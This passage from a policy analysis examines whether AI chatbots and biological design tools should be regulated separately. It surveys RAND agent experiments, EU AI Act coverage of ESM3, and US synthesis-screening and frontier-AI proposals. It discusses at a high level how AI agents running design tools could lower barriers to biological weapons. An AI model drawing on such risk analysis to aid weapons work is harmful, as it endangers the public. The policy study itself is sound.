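The argument for the division relied only on specialist software keeping non-specialists out. That is now doubtful, even though an agent that can run two tools in a prepared environment is still far from able to carry out a weapons project. The boundary is also blurring because chatbots can help build design tools. In one of the toxin cases that Anthropic disclosed, a researcher had used Claude to help build a generative design tool, with the stated aim of finding new medicines.

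The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) argues that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that evaluators miss when they test each alone. For example, separate tests might clear an LLM because it cannot design a useful protein, and a design tool because only specialists can run it. Both conclusions are wrong if the LLM can run the tool.

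According to the Forum, agents could lower barriers by choosing tools, preparing their inputs and interpreting the results. They could also increase the maximum possible harm by linking several tools into one process that even an expert would find hard to coordinate. The Forum wants evaluators to test such multi-step work, and developers to monitor agents differently from chatbots, since the warning signs may be scattered across code, data access and calls to other software. The brief draws on expert opinion and experiments done by others, and its claims about whole workflows are mostly forecasts.

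### Three alternatives to the division

If the danger comes from combining AI agents with biological tools, governments could regulate them together. A developer would have to test an agent with high-risk biological tools before release, and riskier workflows would need extra authorisation, logging or human review. An advantage of this approach is that it examines what a user would actually have available. The Belfer Center's analysis also traces the risk to a combination, but a broader one of advanced AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing.

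Often nobody is responsible for the combination of an LLM and a design tool. A user can connect an open-weight LLM to a downloaded design tool at home without either developer knowing. There are also many combinations to test. RAND tested seven models with two tools, which made 14 pairs. Testing the same models with all 13 Red tools would mean 91 pairs, not counting agents that use several tools in sequence.

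Another approach is to define the models covered by their training data or capabilities, rather than by whether they are chatbots or design tools. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Bloomfield and colleagues, was concerned with models that were either trained on biological data or able to manipulate it. A capable enough LLM would qualify. Under a law written this way, developers could not avoid the rules by adding a chat window, and legislators would not need to amend the law each time the technology took a new form.

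The training-data criterion is easier to apply than the capability criterion because developers know what data they used. But an agent can get its design ability from another program without having trained on any of the relevant data. Only the capability criterion would cover such an agent, and only if evaluators tested it with the tool attached. Capability-based rules therefore need much the same joint testing as rules for the combined system. They also face the problem Halstead raised about red-teaming, which is that a successful test may itself create something dangerous.

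A government could also focus less on AI and more on the physical steps. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis's December 2024 toolkit for CSET, describes how biological harm can occur with or without AI and includes safeguards that don't depend on AI. Controls on materials, equipment and laboratories don't require regulators to predict what the next model will do, and they also work against people who don't use AI. The laboratory trial lends this approach some support, because 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core sequence even with a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials.

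Physical controls are weakest against people who already have what they need. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases planned to rely on established laboratories, and a check on new customers would do little to stop them. Synthesis screening is also less reliable for new designs, which are the main worry about design tools. If robots take over more of the handling, a shortage of skilled workers will offer less protection.

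### Joint assessment with separate measures

Defenders of separate measures can accept most of this. Their best reply is that governments may need to assess the risk from an agent and a tool together, but the people who can act on the assessment still control different things. An LLM company can refuse requests and monitor its agents. A tool developer can decide whether to publish the weights, and a DNA supplier can check an order. Telling all three to manage "the combined system" would leave each unsure what to do.

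The Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this in its own brief. It says that the leading AI developers are in no position to monitor the wider range of biological tools, and it still sees a need for synthesis screening and for distinguishing between tools by risk. Its members have an interest in sharing responsibility, but the practical point is sound. RAND's results also support it, since refusals by Claude and GPT-5.5 prevented most attempts at the viral tasks without any change to the tools. The open-weight models show why safeguards on LLMs are not enough on their own.

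The reply works only if the separate measures take account of one another. A developer may have published a tool openly because only specialists could run it, and that reasoning fails once an agent can run it for non-specialists. RAND is developing a continuously updated successor to the Global Risk Index that will assess tools' accessibility as well as their capabilities, so it could in principle reflect such a change. But a higher rating would come too late to restrict access to a tool that people have already downloaded, so any new precautions would have to come from the companies that run the agents and the suppliers that make the DNA.

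## How far governments and institutions have adopted the division

Governments have seldom written the division into law, and most laws and bills concern general-purpose models or synthetic DNA. The clearest example of the division, US Executive Order 14110, was in force from October 2023 to January 2025, and no later US measure has restored its separate threshold for biological models. Advisory bodies have adopted the division more readily.

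### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order required developers to report to the federal government if training an AI model took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained "primarily on biological sequence data".

According to Halstead, developers had a binding duty to describe their plans and their strategies for managing risk, including any efforts to identify dangerous capabilities and protect the model from theft. But no US regulation required them to assess the risks of a biological tool or to hold back a dangerous one.

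Very few biological models exceeded the threshold, probably two. In the main text of the 2024 post, Halstead says the threshold may apply to only one existing model, but the appendix lists three that appeared to exceed it: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Halstead doesn't explain the discrepancy. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model, exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, and ESM3's largest version exceeded it by a factor of about ten. Galactica is more doubtful because Meta built it as a language model for science and trained it largely on scientific text.

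Galactica also shows a weakness in the order's wording. A developer who trained a model mostly on text but partly on biological sequences would have had to report it only at 10^26 operations. The order was thus most lenient toward hybrid models, which Sandbrink had already suggested might become the most powerful design tools.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty for both kinds of model. Since the lower threshold had covered few biological models, the government lost little information about them. The revocation had a larger effect on synthesis screening, because the order was also the basis for the federal screening framework of 2024.

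### Advisory bodies in the United States

One of the first official bodies to take up the distinction was the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to advise it. In a short paper, *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), the commission's staff told policymakers to consider the type of tool and the user's skill and intentions. They cited Batalis's CSET explainer and adapted its table, with columns for LLMs and design tools and rows for amateurs and experts.

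The staff saw no current risk of concern in two of the four cells, experts using LLMs and amateurs using design tools. Later evidence has challenged both judgements. Anthropic's 2026 cases involved trained scientists who used an LLM, and RAND's experiment with AI agents suggests that amateurs may no longer need to operate biological tools themselves.

The staff did foresee the second problem. They noted that one company had announced a chatbot that could control a suite of design tools, though only the company's employees could use it. They suggested that policymakers consider safeguards for such combinations, and they asked for a "dynamic approach rather than a one-size-fits-all solution". The paper was advisory and, according to a notice at the end, didn't necessarily represent the commission's official position.

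Later in 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked the public how developers and users should handle chemical and biological AI models responsibly. The request treated these models as a separate subject but imposed no duties. In CSET's reply, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, Batalis and Venkatram argued for safety evaluations suited to each kind of system. They also referred the institute to Batalis's toolkit on biological risk, which traces two routes to harm, a deliberate attack and a laboratory accident, and identifies possible safeguards at each planning and physical stage. CSET was therefore recommending separate tests for different kinds of AI system as one part of a biosecurity policy that was not organised around AI.

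In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research organisation, summarised an expert discussion that still drew the distinction. Some participants stressed that LLMs could give more people useful biological knowledge, and others that design tools could make sophisticated actors more dangerous. The federation called these risks diffusion and amplification, and concluded that together they complicate governments' traditional uniform approach to weapons of mass destruction.

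### The EU and the UK

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it probably does not cover most specialised biological tools. Its main safety duties for AI models fall on providers of "general-purpose" models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the dangers their models create. A model can be classed as having systemic risk only if it is general-purpose.

The Act also regulates certain high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, but Halstead thought these rules were unlikely to cover biological design tools either. The high-risk category depends on what a system is intended for, and developers don't intend their protein models for weapons. Biological weapons are also missing from the Act's list of high-risk areas, and the European Commission cannot add a new area without the approval of the European Parliament and Council.

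Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act's safety duties should cover ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein design model, though they concede that the duties do not appear to cover it now. Their legal argument starts from the definition of a general-purpose model, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not say whether those tasks can all fall within one field. ESM3 can predict protein structures, generate sequences, annotate functions and help design new proteins.

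Other parts of the Act give this reading some support. An explanatory recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Another recital includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. An annex lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission may consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it falls below the automatic threshold of 10^25 operations.

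The Commission's own guidelines support the contrary reading. They suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission reasons that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Models for chess, weather and physical systems, for example, fall outside the definition. ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions, so it does not meet the language criterion if "language" means human language.

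The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, the contrary reading currently seems stronger. The annex that mentions biological sequences helps the Commission decide which general-purpose models are dangerous, but it doesn't make a specialised model general-purpose.

The compute test may be another obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, and say that it took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That figure looks too high for a model of its size. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of units of training data, called tokens, and then by six. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives

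6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

operations for one pass through the data. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, and users can reach that one only through the company's filtered service. If so, the downloadable version probably falls below 10^23 operations, and dropping the language test would not be enough to bring it within the guidelines' criterion.

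The policy argument for covering ESM3 is also uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues judge that the model could make four of seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they acknowledge that their assessment is subjective, and that they relied on ESM3's documentation and did not test the model.

They suggest three remedies. The Commission could adopt a broader reading of "general-purpose" and designate ESM3 directly, preferably while also revising its guidelines. They consider this the easiest short-term option. Legislators could instead amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, which would be more robust but slower. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, although these would do little about misuse inside the EU.

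For now, European law regulates language models but not most specialised biological models. Halstead expected the EU AI Act to cover future general-purpose models that combine an LLM with a biological tool. But if a user connects a separate LLM to ESM3, only the LLM's provider is likely to have duties under the Act.

The United Kingdom has no binding rules for either kind of model. Its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, works mainly on general-purpose systems but has also supported research on biological tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the government that these tools would probably need different measures from those for frontier models, and that any measures should not unduly hinder innovation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also proposed separate approaches, with a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI and defensive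 measures against risks from biological design tools.

The British government elected in 2024 had promised legislation on frontier AI, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet delivered. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

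### Synthesis screening after the order

Synthesis screening has made more political progress than rules for biological AI models. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counted three US federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. Many of these were reports, letters or bills that did not become law. They attribute the momentum partly to support from both parties and from the industry, which has broadly favoured legal requirements.

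The status of the existing federal policy has nevertheless been uncertain. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that government guidance began in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice". The 2024 framework made federal research funding conditional on using suppliers that screen orders. Its first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. A second, planned for October 2026, would have extended screening to sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even when they don't come from a listed agent. That change was particularly relevant to AI-designed sequences.

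Nine days after the planned start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) explains that the order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens. Mehta and Hopkins report that the new framework was still pending in March 2026, about seven months after the deadline.

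The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that federally funded institutions use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen sequences and verify customers, with enforcement rather than voluntary assurances. It also recommends that suppliers share data that could reveal malicious customers. The plan calls for the government to evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks, but it proposes no separate regime for biological design tools. It is a policy statement and does not itself bind companies.

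The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, welcomed the plan's attention to biosecurity. But its *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough if designing new organisms becomes relatively easy. CSIS thought this was well beyond the AI systems of the time, though perhaps closer than it seemed.

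In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a more ambitious proposal, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Mehta and Hopkins describe as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Their survey compares the bill's status with that of other measures.

| Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **US framework (2024)** | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers | Funding condition; replacement pending in March 2026 |
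| **US Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (2026)** | Private suppliers, whoever their customers are | Proposed |
| **UK screening guidance (2024)** | Nobody is obliged to; the guidance covers suppliers and users | Advisory |
| **EU Biotech Act (2025)** | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
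| **New Zealand Gene Technology Bill** | Private suppliers | Proposed; stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

A US law could affect suppliers abroad because American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have a publicly identifiable screening system. Others may screen without saying so, but customers and regulators cannot easily tell.

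Support for screening DNA orders is weak evidence of support for separate AI rules, because a government can require screening without deciding whether chatbots and biological design tools need different treatment. This may be partly why screening has been easier to agree on.

### The proposals of late 2026

Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. The news site Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model is released.

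It is unclear whether any of these measures would apply to specialised biological tools, as that depends on how each defines the models it covers. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or even 10^25, would exclude every biological model for which Epoch AI's 2026 survey has a compute estimate. A definition based on dangerous capabilities could include some of these models, but the regulator would then need a safe way to test for those capabilities.

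Two large advisory policy studies from August 2026 offer more detailed plans. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, discusses general-purpose models and biological AI tools in separate parts of its prevention chapter, with about 19 pages on the models and four on the tools. Biological data and synthesis screening also have their own parts.

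The Belfer Center report's main recommendation reunites the subjects under a single federal framework for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of compute and biological capability, "independently or when combined". The framework's requirements would vary with the risks of design, synthesis and research. The report also recommends mandatory biosecurity evaluations of high-risk systems before release and mandatory monitoring for misuse afterwards, with a federal body setting the testing standards. This is close to assessing an agent and a tool jointly while giving their developers different duties. But if a model had to pass both the compute and the capability thresholds to be covered, a specialised model that used too little compute could fall outside the framework even if it was dangerous.

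The second study, from RAND, is organised around attackers rather than kinds of AI. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), an Axios article, reports that RAND recommends nine measures to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) adds that RAND considered six types of attacker, from individuals with few resources to states with research close to that of the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme is much harder to block, so RAND relies more on deterring it. The study covers only events at least roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

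RAND's plan still gives design tools some separate attention. Steph Guerra, its lead author, told Axios that many of the tools and datasets in pharmaceutical companies are already proprietary, and that openly available ones from universities and research institutes are more worrying. Guerra proposes tiered access to the data most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists can still use it. This would extend managed access beyond finished models to data.

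Other recent advice favours several layers of protection. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for stronger safeguards on commercial AI. The commission also called for screening and monitoring wherever a digital design could become physical material, because people can download and alter open models without any company's oversight. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) considers both general-purpose AI and design tools, and arranges possible measures by the steps someone would take to create a biological threat.

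Layered plans require a lot from governments. According to ScholarPeer, several of RAND's nine measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.
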